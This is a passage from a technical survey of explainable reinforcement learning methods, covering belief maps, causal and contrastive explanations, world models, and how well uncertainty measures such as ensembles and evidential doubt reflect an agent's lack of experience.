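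Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else, $s'$ is the next state, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in $s'$. This is the Q-learning rule with visits in place of rewards. The entries therefore estimate the occupancy frequencies that Khan's explanations use, and the program obtains them without estimating any transition probabilities.

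In the course adviser example, if the learning rate is set to average the twenty cases, the entry for the state worth 10 is 0.9 × 17/20 = 0.765. Dividing this by the discount factor gives the frequency, 0.85. An action that always led to a state worth 8.5 would have the same Q-value, 7.65, but its map would have an entry of 0.9 for that state and none for the state worth 10.

Yau and colleagues proved that the map always agrees with the Q-values if both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. Multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for its state-action pair and adding the products gives exactly $Q(s,a)$. In the example, 0.765 × 10 = 7.65. The proof is by induction, since the sum and $Q(s,a)$ both start at zero and every update changes them in the same way, using the same learning rate and next action.

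This result means the map reflects the agent's Q-values, including any errors in them. If the true frequency of finishing is 0.65, the map still gives 0.85.

The guarantee does not hold for neural networks. Their random initial weights make the map and the Q-values disagree from the start, so the base case of the induction fails. Yau and colleagues trained networks to produce belief maps anyway and found the maps informative. But they warn that a map could attribute to the agent an intention it doesn't have, and that someone might then make a harmful correction.

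Yau and colleagues' clearest example is a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player draws cards ("hits") to get close to 21 and loses by going over ("going bust"). They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of stored experience. The starting hand was 7, and the dealer showed a 5. The poorly trained agent's belief map had a higher expected frequency of going bust after a hit, and this agent stopped drawing too early. No single card can take a hand of 7 above 21, so the additional busts in the map must come from later draws.

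The explanation "It stops early because it expects to go bust" is therefore faithful to the agent, but the agent overestimates that risk. Running its policy in the real game would not have revealed the overestimate. However, the evidence consists of plots for one starting hand. The simplified game uses an infinite supply of cards, so its true probabilities are easy to calculate, and one could measure exactly how far each map is from them.

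A belief map also doesn't record how many cases each entry is based on, and the length of training is a poor guide to how reliable an entry is. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent for 500,000 games with a learning rate of 0.1. If that rate is constant, the newest results count most, and the estimate for an immediate result such as going bust is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 cases.

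In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the belief map showed a much wider spread of futures than any simulated run. The physics is deterministic, so the same start always leads to the same path. But the agent received only a coarse version of the state, with 162 possible values, so it could not distinguish between starts that lead to different paths. More training would not have narrowed the spread, though a more detailed state could have.

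A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show when something is likely to happen. Later methods added this information. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) modified the agent's value estimate so that it predicts each of the next $N$ rewards separately. They use these predictions to estimate when a reward will arrive, how large it will be, and how confident the agent is of receiving it. If a reward is always either 0 or 1, an expected reward of 0.85 means a 0.85 probability of receiving it, so this confidence reflects only aleatoric uncertainty.

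Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, extended the idea from rewards to any outcome a user cares about. For an outcome function $o$, they define the expected future outcome $h$ steps after an action as

$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\big]$$

If $o$ is 1 when some event occurs and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that the event occurs at step $h$. The method learns the predictions directly from experience, using predictions for shorter horizons to learn those for longer ones. Ruggeri and colleagues prefer this to simulating a learned transition model step by step, because small errors accumulate in the simulation. Errors can still pass from one horizon to the next while the agent is learning, but Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the estimates converge when stored in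 a table. They also report that the explanations were accurate in their experiments.

The explanation must stop at some horizon $H$, and the outcomes it omits can have a total value of up to $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ when each outcome lies between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, as in the handwashing problem, a 20-step explanation could omit as much as 7.2 out of a maximum total value of 20.

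### Comparing the agent's plan with the user's

People often ask why the agent didn't do something else. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) answers such questions by simulating both the agent's choice and the alternative. The method needs a transition model, and if nobody supplies one, a separate machine learning model learns it alongside the agent.

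The method first turns the user's alternative into a complete policy. It adds a bonus $Q_I$ to the agent's own Q-values $Q_t$, large enough to make the actions in the user's question preferable:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative policy follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's normal behavior. The method then simulates both policies in the transition model. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to a forest", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under only one of the policies.

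Van der Waa and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must cross a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall. They evaluated the explanations by surveying people's preferences, which can't show whether the simulated consequences are correct.

Ruggeri and colleagues object that the method uses only the most likely course of events. If the most likely result of each step has a probability of 0.9, the most likely ten-step path has a probability of only 0.35. In the course example, the most likely result of both A and B is a finished degree, so finishing would not appear among the differences, even though the frequencies of 0.8 and 0.7 are the reason for choosing A. Van der Waa and colleagues do mention that the method could keep the whole distribution of paths.

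As training goes on, an agent spends less time on actions it rates poorly, and those are the actions that people ask about when they ask "why not?" The user's alternative may therefore fall in the part of the learned model with the least data. An explanation that the user's route leads to the monster could be based on a single encounter there, early in training.

### Learning which variables influence which

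A list of consequences doesn't show how an action causes them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) represents this process with an action influence model, a structural causal model with separate equations for each action. A person first draws a graph of which variables influence which. Regression then estimates the equations from the agent's stored experience, and each observed step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

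In the main example, an agent plays a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables. To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports the first effect and the last variables before the reward. If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the method uses the equations to simulate the conditions that would favour barracks. In those conditions, there would be three depots instead of the current one. The explanation is that the agent built a depot to have more supply depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

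Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action in six simulated tasks. They picked the action whose equation predicts the largest change in a variable, assuming that the agent takes the action with the biggest effect. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three types of regression.

| Task | Number of actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
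|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 (continuous) | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

It is hard to judge the explanations from these figures. They measure agreement with the agent's behaviour, so a high score doesn't show that the equations describe the environment correctly. A low score might come from the prediction rule, which Madumal and colleagues call an approximation. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as always naming the agent's most frequent action, which could do well in a game where the agent mostly builds one thing.

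Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-drawn graph is also a limitation. Their follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), builds on the same kind of model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), Yu, Ruan and Xing instead learned the graph from data. Their method draws an arrow between an input variable and an output variable if a statistical test finds that the two are still related once all the other inputs are known. Neural networks then learn the equations, with weights that show how strongly each variable matters under a given action.

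Yu and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons with a known causal structure. They designed a simple environment with misleading correlations and measured how many of the true dependencies each method recovered. Their method was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for relying on the network's weights without a statistical test. In a larger task, the version without the test produced false explanations, such as that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time.

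That larger task was a StarCraft II exercise in training as many marines as possible. Even the full method produced a graph with no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues concluded that the agent had not tried building workers often enough to reveal the connection. An explanation based on this graph would leave out the economic reason for building workers.

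A missing arrow can therefore mean either that there is no influence or that there were too few data to detect it, and the graph doesn't show which. In the course example with 20 students per pair, 16 finished after A and 14 after B. A standard test of whether the choice of courses affects finishing gives a p-value of 0.72, so the graph would have no arrow from the choice to finishing. It would then omit the program's reason for recommending A, which is that more students finished after A.

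Yu and colleagues interpreted another missing arrow as evidence about the agent. In a spacecraft-landing task, they found no variable that influenced whether the spacecraft came to rest, and inferred that resting was not an important consideration in the policy. This inference seems too strong. They had learned the graph from 150,000 steps taken by an already trained policy, so the missing arrow reflects what happened in those steps, and the policy may have learned from different experience.

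Yu and colleagues avoided part of this problem in the marine task by using the same model for training and explanation. The agent's choices then depend on the model that the explanation describes, including that model's gaps. In four tasks, agents trained with the sparse causal model performed about as well as those trained with less interpretable models.

### Finding what the user has overlooked

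A user may also be surprised by an agent's behavior because they understand the task differently. Finkelstein and colleagues look for the smallest change to the explainer's model that would make the agent behave as the user expected. For example, a user may expect a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes to a fuel station first. If the taxi still takes the detour when it can drive through walls, the walls are not the reason. If it drives straight to the passenger when it no longer needs fuel, the explanation is that the user didn't know it needed fuel.

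The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the original model and a list of possible changes, such as removing a precondition of an action, ignoring one of its effects, or making its most likely result certain.
2. Apply the smallest change, or combination of changes, that remains untested.
3. Retrain the agent in the changed model and compare its policy with the user's expectations.
4. Stop if they match in every state where the user has an expectation. Otherwise return to step 2.

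This is a version of Dijkstra's algorithm for finding shortest paths. It finds the smallest sufficient change as long as adding a change never brings the model closer to the original. Retraining makes it slow, so Finkelstein and colleagues also tried starting each new agent from the previous policy and testing groups of changes together.

The experiments used 12 simulated environments and combinations of up to three changes. In three of the environments, the program first had to learn the transition probabilities. The score was the share of the user's expectations that the retrained agent met. In the tasks with a single agent, the basic search scored highest, but the fastest version reached 84% even in its worst environment. In one environment, the basic search took more than seven times as long.

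The "users" in these tests were programs that planned with an incomplete model, such as one without walls or fuel, so the researchers knew what each user had overlooked. But the score measures only whether the agent's behaviour came to match the user's expectations, and a different change with the same effect on behaviour would score just as well. The score also doesn't measure how errors in the learned transition probabilities affect the explanation.

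The method assumes that the user is mistaken. Suppose a student expects the program to recommend B, but it recommends A because of its estimates of 0.8 and 0.7. With a single change, making finishing with B certain, B's value rises to 11.2, against 9.0 for A, and the program would recommend B. The explanation would then be that the student overlooked the risk of not finishing with B. But if both frequencies are really 0.76, B is the better choice, and the method would still present the disagreement as the student's oversight.

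Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, took the opposite approach and changed the user's model until the agent's behaviour made sense in it. Their explanations are sets of facts about the agent's model that produce this change and take little effort to convey. They did not need to know the user's model, because they trained a classifier to predict which facts would make a given step understandable. But they too treated the agent's model as the one the user should adopt.

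### Tracing a choice to the numbers in the model

When the agent's model is explicit, one can ask which of its numbers the recommendation depends on. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, built a structural causal model to answer this question. It represents the calculation that produces the policy, and its variables are the transition probabilities, the rewards, the values of states and the chosen actions. The causal models of Madumal and colleagues represent the environment instead.

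Roughly, a variable is a cause of the recommendation if changing it, perhaps together with some others, would change the recommended action. Its degree of responsibility is $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the number of other variables that would also have to change. A variable that could change the recommendation alone has responsibility 1, and one that would require a change in one other variable has responsibility 1/2.

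Nashed and colleagues' framework assumes that the states, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor are all available. Their approximate method, MeanRESP, can analyse a neural network's inputs, but not transitions and rewards that the network doesn't represent explicitly. The sampling errors they analyse come from approximating the causal calculation, not from estimating the transition probabilities.

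Their definition lets a cause take any alternative value. One could instead allow only values that are compatible with the data, and responsibility would then also reflect uncertainty. In the course example, we can restrict each frequency of finishing to its 95% interval:

| Students who finished after A and after B | Can one frequency alone reverse the choice? | Can both together? | Responsibility of each |
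|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20, 14 of 20 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 160 of 200, 140 of 200 | No | Yes | 1/2 |
| 1,600 of 2,000, 1,400 of 2,000 | No | No | None |

An explanation could include a warning that an error in either frequency might change the advice when there are 20 students per pair, and a statement that no plausible error in the two frequencies would change it when there are 2,000. This would require only small changes to the framework, though nobody seems to have tested it.

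### Large world models

The models discussed so far have few variables or small tables. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, worked with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a neural world model from images and trains its policy on that model. They asked what the world would have had to look like for the agent to take the action the user wanted.

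A normal world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action. Each network had 25 million parameters, and the reverse model learned from the same stored experience in reverse order. To produce an explanation, the forward model predicts the result of the action the user wanted, and the reverse model generates an image of a state that could have come before that result. The user compares this image with the agent's actual state.

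Singh and colleagues trained four agents to make coffee from unusual ingredients in a small two-dimensional world similar to Minecraft. They then removed, moved or obstructed an object, a change the agents had never experienced. Because the researchers had made the changes, they knew the right diagnosis, and they measured whether 70 people could find it with and without the generated images. People found it more often with the images.

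This checks the images only indirectly, and the set-up was favourable. Each agent had trained in a single unchanging world, so the reverse model could hardly generate anything but that world, which was the correct one. If an agent had trained in many different worlds, the model could generate a wider range of earlier states, and might produce one that differs from the real one in irrelevant ways.

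The trained agent may also not take the desired action in a generated state. The stored experience includes actions from when the agent was still learning, so the reverse model can generate a state in which the agent once took the action but no longer would. Running the trained policy on the generated state tests this directly.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the reverse model is limited to the kinds of state it was trained on. They add that world models tend to lose dynamics that don't matter to the policy. Van der Waa's learned transition model has the same problem, and a larger network doesn't remove it.

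### Explaining learned rewards

The reward function may also be an estimate, especially when a program has inferred it from human behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains such a function by showing pairs of short action sequences that start in the same state, with the average reward the function gives each. If a car receives less reward for swerving than for driving straight, a user can guess that the function penalises swerving.

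The experiment took place in a simulated burning building where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. An expert agent trained on a known reward function produced 1,000 demonstrations, and an inverse reinforcement learning method inferred a new reward function from them. A search algorithm then chose pairs of sequences that scored well on six criteria, such as similarity to each other and a large difference in reward.

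To measure how informative the pairs were, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network on 800 of them and had it predict the learned rewards of new sequences. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the learned rewards, so they explained no more than 36% of the variation. The network predicted much better when trained on pairs from the search algorithm than on random pairs. The experiment covered one learned reward function in one environment, and the network used 46 hand-designed features. People might learn more or less from the same pairs.

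The correlation measures agreement with the learned reward function. Wehner and colleagues also had the original reward function, which they had used to train the expert, so one could use the same set-up to test whether the explanations help someone find where the two functions differ. That would be closer to their aim of helping users detect a reward function that doesn't match their values.

Potential shaping can make these pairs misleading. In the earlier two-term example, sequences ending at the halfway point would suggest that the two programs have different goals, although both give the same advice. Longer sequences might not help, because Wehner and colleagues display an average of undiscounted rewards, which can differ between the two reward functions even when the total discounted reward is the same.

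## Simulation experiments: explanations that report uncertainty

Most of the explanations described so far present a model's predictions without indicating how far off they might be. Some methods also report a measure of uncertainty, which, depending on the method, may reflect randomness in the environment, a lack of experience, features that the agent cannot see, or the chance that the explanation misdescribes the agent's model. The Waterloo students who asked for the sample size wanted to know about lack of experience, which is hard to measure in a neural network.

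### Spread in the observed outcomes

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, search an agent's history for situations worth showing to a user. Their program counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and turns the counts into estimated transition probabilities. It treats a transition as uncertain if the probabilities of the $N$ possible next states are close to equal. The measure is called evenness:

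$$\xi = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln N}$$

Evenness is 1 when all outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one outcome has all the probability.

Suppose one action flips a fair coin, and the agent has taken it 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads. The evenness is 1, so the program flags the transition as highly uncertain, even though the agent's estimate of the probability of heads is very precise, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.51. Another action flips a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The agent has taken it twice and seen two heads, so the estimated probability of heads is 1 and the evenness is 0. The program treats this transition as certain, although the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 1.

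Evenness estimates aleatoric uncertainty. In the course example, it is 0.61 whether 17 of 20 students finished or 1,700 of 2,000. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that an agent could ask a person for help when a transition is very uncertain. The agent would then ask about the fair coin, where help would be pointless, but not about the biased coin.

The framework does provide the missing information, but in a separate analysis that lists states, actions and transitions the agent has rarely experienced. That analysis would identify the biased coin. A user would have to combine the two analyses to learn that the apparent certainty is based on only two cases.

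### Disagreement among several models

In a later toolkit for agents that use neural networks, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, measure lack of experience more directly. The toolkit uses an ensemble, a set of $K$ models of the environment that each learn from a different random sample of the agent's stored experience. Where experience is plentiful, the models should make similar predictions. Where it is scarce, they are more likely to differ. The toolkit calls the resulting score familiarity:

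$$\mathcal{F}(t) = 1 - \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} d\big(s_{t+1}^{i},\, s_{t+1}^{j}\big)$$

Here $s_{t+1}^{i}$ is the next state that model $i$ predicts, and $d$ is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. The sum counts every pair of models twice.

Suppose three models learn from different samples of the twenty student records and estimate the frequency of finishing as 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. If $d$ is the difference between two estimates, the three distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The sum counts each pair twice, so it is 0.8, and familiarity is 1 − (2/9) × 0.8, or about 0.82. With 2,000 records, the estimates might be 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86, and familiarity would be about 0.98. Unlike evenness, this score rises with the amount of data.

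It also handles the fair coin correctly, because models trained on thousands of flips all estimate a probability close to 0.5. But it can fail on the biased coin. Both recorded flips were heads, so every sample of them contains only heads. Models that just count flips would all predict heads with certainty, and familiarity would be 1. Neural networks start from different random weights, so their predictions may differ more, but not necessarily by enough.

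The models can also share an error. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulation, every model in an ensemble trained without the glucose variable could learn the same misleading frequencies. The toolkit also uses cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so it would count two predictions as identical even if every number in one were double the corresponding number in the other.

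Sequeira and Gervasio tested the toolkit on three agents, which played the arcade game Breakout, controlled a one-legged hopping robot and fought battles in StarCraft II. They could compute familiarity only for the robot agent, because only its learning algorithm trained an ensemble. Its average familiarity over 1,000 test runs was close to the maximum of 1, so they concluded that it had plenty of experience with its environment. That is plausible, but the runs took place in the environment where the agent had trained, so they do not show that the score would fall in an unfamiliar one.

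The toolkit also has a score called confidence, which is high when the policy strongly prefers one action. The name can mislead users, because a low score does not necessarily mean that the policy is poorly trained. The same robot performed very well, although its average confidence was −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its confidence in controlling the foot joint rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect.

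### Confidence in a single statement

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) attach a probability to each fact an explanation uses. A user proposes an alternative plan, and the program explains why it would fail or cost more. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, moving left fails because there is a skull on the left. The explanation uses concepts the user already knows, and a separate classifier detects each concept in the agent's states.

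To find the reason for a failure, the program samples states in which the failed action does work. A concept that is present in all of them may be a precondition, something that must be true for the action to succeed. But it may also be present by coincidence, especially if it is common. Let $b$ be the current probability that the concept is a precondition, and $q$ the share of all states in which it is present. If the classifiers make no errors, each new state where the action works and the concept is present changes $b$ to

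$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{b}{b + q\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a student asks why they cannot take a certain course, and the candidate reason is that they have not passed statistics. Only 20% of all students have passed it, and $b$ starts at 0.5. The first enrolled student in the sample has passed statistics, which raises $b$ to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.83. A second such student raises it to 0.96 and a third to 0.99. If the candidate were first-year mathematics, which 95% of students have passed, three enrolled students who had passed it would raise $b$ only to 0.54, and it would take 90 to reach 0.99.

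If the classifiers were perfect, one enrolled student who had not taken statistics would rule out statistics as a precondition. If the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, that observation may be a classification error, so the probability that statistics is a precondition falls from 0.99 to 0.58 rather than to 0. A similar calculation applies to statements about costs, where $q$ is the share of cases in which the action costs at least the stated amount.

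Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failed plans in Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They had made the variants themselves, for instance by raising the cost of pushing a box from certain squares, so they knew the right explanations. The program found the correct precondition or cost in every case. Its average confidence was 0.9996 and 0.998 for the two cost rules in Sokoban, and 0.86 for one of the failed plans in Montezuma's Revenge. For the other three plans, it was only about 0.50 to 0.51, because the relevant concepts were true in most states.

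Those three figures seem too low. The formula updates each concept separately, but the search had also eliminated every other candidate. If the list of concepts was complete, the remaining one had to be the reason.

Errors in the other direction are also possible. The experiments assumed that concepts occur independently, although many of the concepts that people supplied for Sokoban overlapped. If exactly the same students have passed statistics and calculus, three enrolled students would also give calculus a 0.99 probability of being required, even if it isn't. The full formula avoids this by accounting for the other concepts.

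A more basic limit is that the program draws its samples from the agent's model, so a confidence of 0.99 concerns only whether the explanation describes that model correctly. This made no difference in the tests, because the agent's model was the game itself. But if the course adviser had learned a model that wrongly requires statistics, drawing more samples from it would push the confidence in an explanation citing that requirement towards 1. The method therefore measures epistemic uncertainty about the agent's model, whereas the earlier posterior probability of 0.71 that course pair A is better concerned the students themselves.

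### Uncertainty caused by missing features and by chance

*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) explains which parts of an observation make an agent's outcome more or less certain. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. A feature's Shapley value is the change in uncertainty when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

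If the agent sees only a subset $C$ of the features, the variance of the return $G$ after action $a$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G \mid o_C, a) = \operatorname{Var}\big(Q(O,a) \mid o_C\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid O,a) \mid o_C\big]$$

Here $o_C$ is the visible part of the observation and $O$ is the full observation. Farhadyar and colleagues call the first part of the uncertainty observational uncertainty, because it comes from not seeing the remaining features. The second part, inherent uncertainty, remains even when every feature is visible, for example because an opponent moves at random.

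In the course example, suppose that half the students have strong grades and 95% of them finish, while the other half have weak grades and 75% of them finish. Finishing is worth 10, and there is no discounting. If the program doesn't have a student's grades, the variance of the return is 12.75. The expected returns for the two groups are 9.5 and 7.5, which gives an observational variance of 1. The other 11.75 is inherent, the average of 4.75 for strong students and 18.75 for weak ones. Learning that a student's grades are strong reduces the total variance by 8, while learning that they are weak increases it by 6 because the outcome is then harder to predict.

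EXPOSURE uses one neural network both to choose actions and to fill in missing features. The network learns from observations with random parts removed, so it can predict from any subset of features. The method also explains a third quantity, belief uncertainty, which measures how many completions of the missing features remain plausible, even if they all lead to the same return.

Farhadyar and colleagues tested the method on two games small enough to compute exact Shapley values. In tic-tac-toe, the whole board is visible and the randomness comes from the opponent, which either moved at random throughout or became almost perfect during training. In Minesweeper, played on a 4×4 board with three mines, the randomness comes from the hidden mines. Tic-tac-toe has nine cells, so it has 512 subsets of visible cells, while the Minesweeper board has 65,536. The table gives the average rank correlation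 between the method's Shapley values and the exact ones, where 1 means both rank the cells in the same order.

| Game | Expected return | Inherent uncertainty | Belief uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Tic-tac-toe, strong opponent | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Minesweeper | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

For observational uncertainty, the correlation in tic-tac-toe was 0.64 when the opponent was random and 0.42 when it was strong. The method was more accurate than two alternatives on every quantity they could also explain, though only slightly for expected return with the random opponent.

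The exact values, except those for belief uncertainty, come from the agent's own predictions for the full board. The correlations therefore measure faithfulness to the agent, not accuracy about the game. Farhadyar and colleagues also point out that agreement in rank doesn't show that the sizes of the estimates are right.

They list the absence of epistemic uncertainty as a limitation. Observational uncertainty is not epistemic, even though seeing more would reduce it, because a perfectly trained agent would still have it when features are missing. Epistemic uncertainty here would be uncertainty about the frequencies 0.95 and 0.75. Every variance in the example, and the explanation, would be the same whether the 0.95 came from 19 of 20 strong students or 1,900 of 2,000. When the transition probabilities are unknown, whether the recommendation might be wrong depends on this epistemic uncertainty.

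### Learned models that stay confident

Of these measures, only ensemble disagreement reflects the agent's lack of experience. It is also the usual choice for large world models. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that a single neural network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs and recommends ensembles as a practical remedy. Experiments with both kinds of agent give reasons for caution.

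Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that epistemic uncertainty should fall as an agent trains in an environment and be higher in very different environments. They added four methods of estimating uncertainty to a model-free agent and tested them on three simple control tasks. Ensembles failed both tests, because their uncertainty did not shrink with training and they were poor at recognising states made of random noise. Dropout, which compares predictions from a network with different parts switched off at random, failed in the same ways.

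Only an evidential network passed both tests. This type of network estimates how much training data lies near the current state and treats that estimate as a count, like the number of students in the Beta distributions from the earlier course example.

Errors can also accumulate when a world model predicts many steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of network at the centre of DreamerV3, the agent Singh and colleagues used to generate images for explanations. This type of network compresses each camera image into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. They trained five agents on each of four simulated movement tasks, for a million steps each, and measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five additional networks that predicted the next internal state.

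For each agent, they selected the ten starting states with the most disagreement (unfamiliar starts) and the ten with the least (familiar starts). From each start, they made ten predictions of 50 steps each, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted and simulated body positions. Disagreement was high at first from unfamiliar starts but soon fell to the level for familiar starts, where it stayed low. The error in the predicted positions grew in both cases.

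This is probably because the predictions drift towards situations that were common in training. The networks agree about these situations, even though the actions would not have led there in reality. The evidence for the drift is mostly two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings. The predicted rewards were also systematically too high, apparently because the common situations were often successful. When the model received new observations at every step, it predicted rewards accurately.

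An explanation that reports the disagreement at the end of such a prediction would therefore show the least uncertainty about the part most likely to be wrong. For instance, it could give low uncertainty for a prediction that a robot will be running steadily after 50 steps, even though the real robot would already have fallen.

The test may even understate the problem. Berger and colleagues used the ensemble's disagreement to choose the unfamiliar starting states, so disagreement did signal unfamiliarity in these states, at least initially. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) describes another failure without a warning, in a driving model whose predictions seemed to lose more task-relevant information the further ahead they looked. But the network used to measure this information was trained on states updated with observations, which may account for some of the loss.

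### Estimating the amount of evidence

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the overconfidence to a constant in the standard design. DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every prediction so that no outcome has a probability of zero. The paper shows that this is equivalent to assuming 198 observations behind every transition, including those the agent has never experienced.

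They replace the constant with a quantity called doubt:

$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}$$

Here $S$ is the amount of evidence for the transition and $W$ is the weight of the prior, which is 2 in the paper's example. The prediction is a mixture of the observed frequencies, with weight $1-u$, and a uniform distribution, with weight $u$.

If $S$ were an exact count, this would distinguish the two coins. With 10,000 flips of the fair coin, doubt is 0.0002, which the method raises to its minimum of 0.01. With two flips of the biased coin, doubt is 0.5, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 instead of 1.

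A neural network has no such count, so the method has to learn $S$. During training, a penalty pulls the evidence for every transition towards zero, and only transitions the agent has experienced counteract it. Experiments therefore have to test how closely the learned $S$ follows the agent's actual experience.

In one experiment, the researchers trained agents in a maze and then opened a door to a sealed room. Its walls looked like those elsewhere, so only the layout was new. The table gives the probability that a random view of the new room received a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar view. This probability would be 0.5 if the score could not distinguish new views from familiar ones.

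| World model | Doubt | Spread of the prediction | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Values below 0.5 mean that the score tended to be lower in the new room. With DreamerV3, a user relying on either of the usual measures would have concluded that the room the agent had never seen was more familiar than the rest of the maze.

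The researchers also replaced the actions in predicted sequences with random ones. With DreamerV3, average doubt rose by between 30% and 133% across four tasks, while ensemble disagreement changed by less than 10%. In another test, doubt crossed an alarm level before each of 20 falls in a simulation, while the spread of the prediction gave no warning before any of them. This count doesn't show how often the alarm would sound without a fall following.

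Wen and colleagues convert the doubt at each step of a prediction into a trust score and multiply the scores along the sequence, so that early uncertainty still counts at later steps. Suppose the first five steps each have a doubt of 0.2 and all later steps have the minimum of 0.01. At step 50 the doubt is 0.01, but the accumulated trust is only 0.34, because familiar steps cannot restore the trust lost earlier. This addresses the pattern that Berger and colleagues found with unfamiliar starts. It would help less with familiar starts if doubt, like ensemble disagreement, stayed low while the errors grew.

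In one task, discarding the least trusted fifth of predicted steps removed 32% of the prediction error, compared with 19% when the researchers chose steps by their individual uncertainty. But later steps usually have larger errors, and across all steps, choosing only by how far ahead a step was worked about as well as choosing by trust. Among steps equally far ahead, discarding the least trusted ones still removed up to 23% of the error.

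Trust also improved behaviour in one demonstration. An agent that turned back when its doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 for the same agent without this rule. The comparison used a single pair of runs with the same starting conditions, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that the rule typically helps.

Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone will not solve the problem, and that these models must represent the world differently. The results of Wen and colleagues are encouraging, but they mainly concern whether uncertainty is higher in the right places. They do not show what a particular value means. A trust score of 0.34, for example, is not a 34% probability that the prediction is correct.

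### Putting an uncertainty estimate into an explanation

Reporting an inaccurate uncertainty estimate may do more harm than reporting no estimate. A student who sees only "85% finish" may ask how many cases the figure is based on, but one who sees "85% finish, low uncertainty" has less reason to ask.

A program that keeps counts can avoid this problem by showing them, or an interval calculated from them. "17 of 20 students" makes sense even to someone who has never heard of epistemic uncertainty. With a neural network, the designer needs a substitute for the count and can test it in a simulator before any user sees it. If the program gives 90% intervals for the frequencies it predicts, about 90% of those intervals should contain the true frequency.

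The designer should run this test separately for rarely visited states and for predictions many steps ahead. If 95% of the test cases are familiar and their intervals are right 94% of the time, the overall figure will be about 90% even if the intervals for unfamiliar cases are right only 14% of the time. Until a measure has passed such a test, an explanation can use it only to warn that one prediction is less reliable than another, and only if the designer has shown that higher scores go with larger errors.

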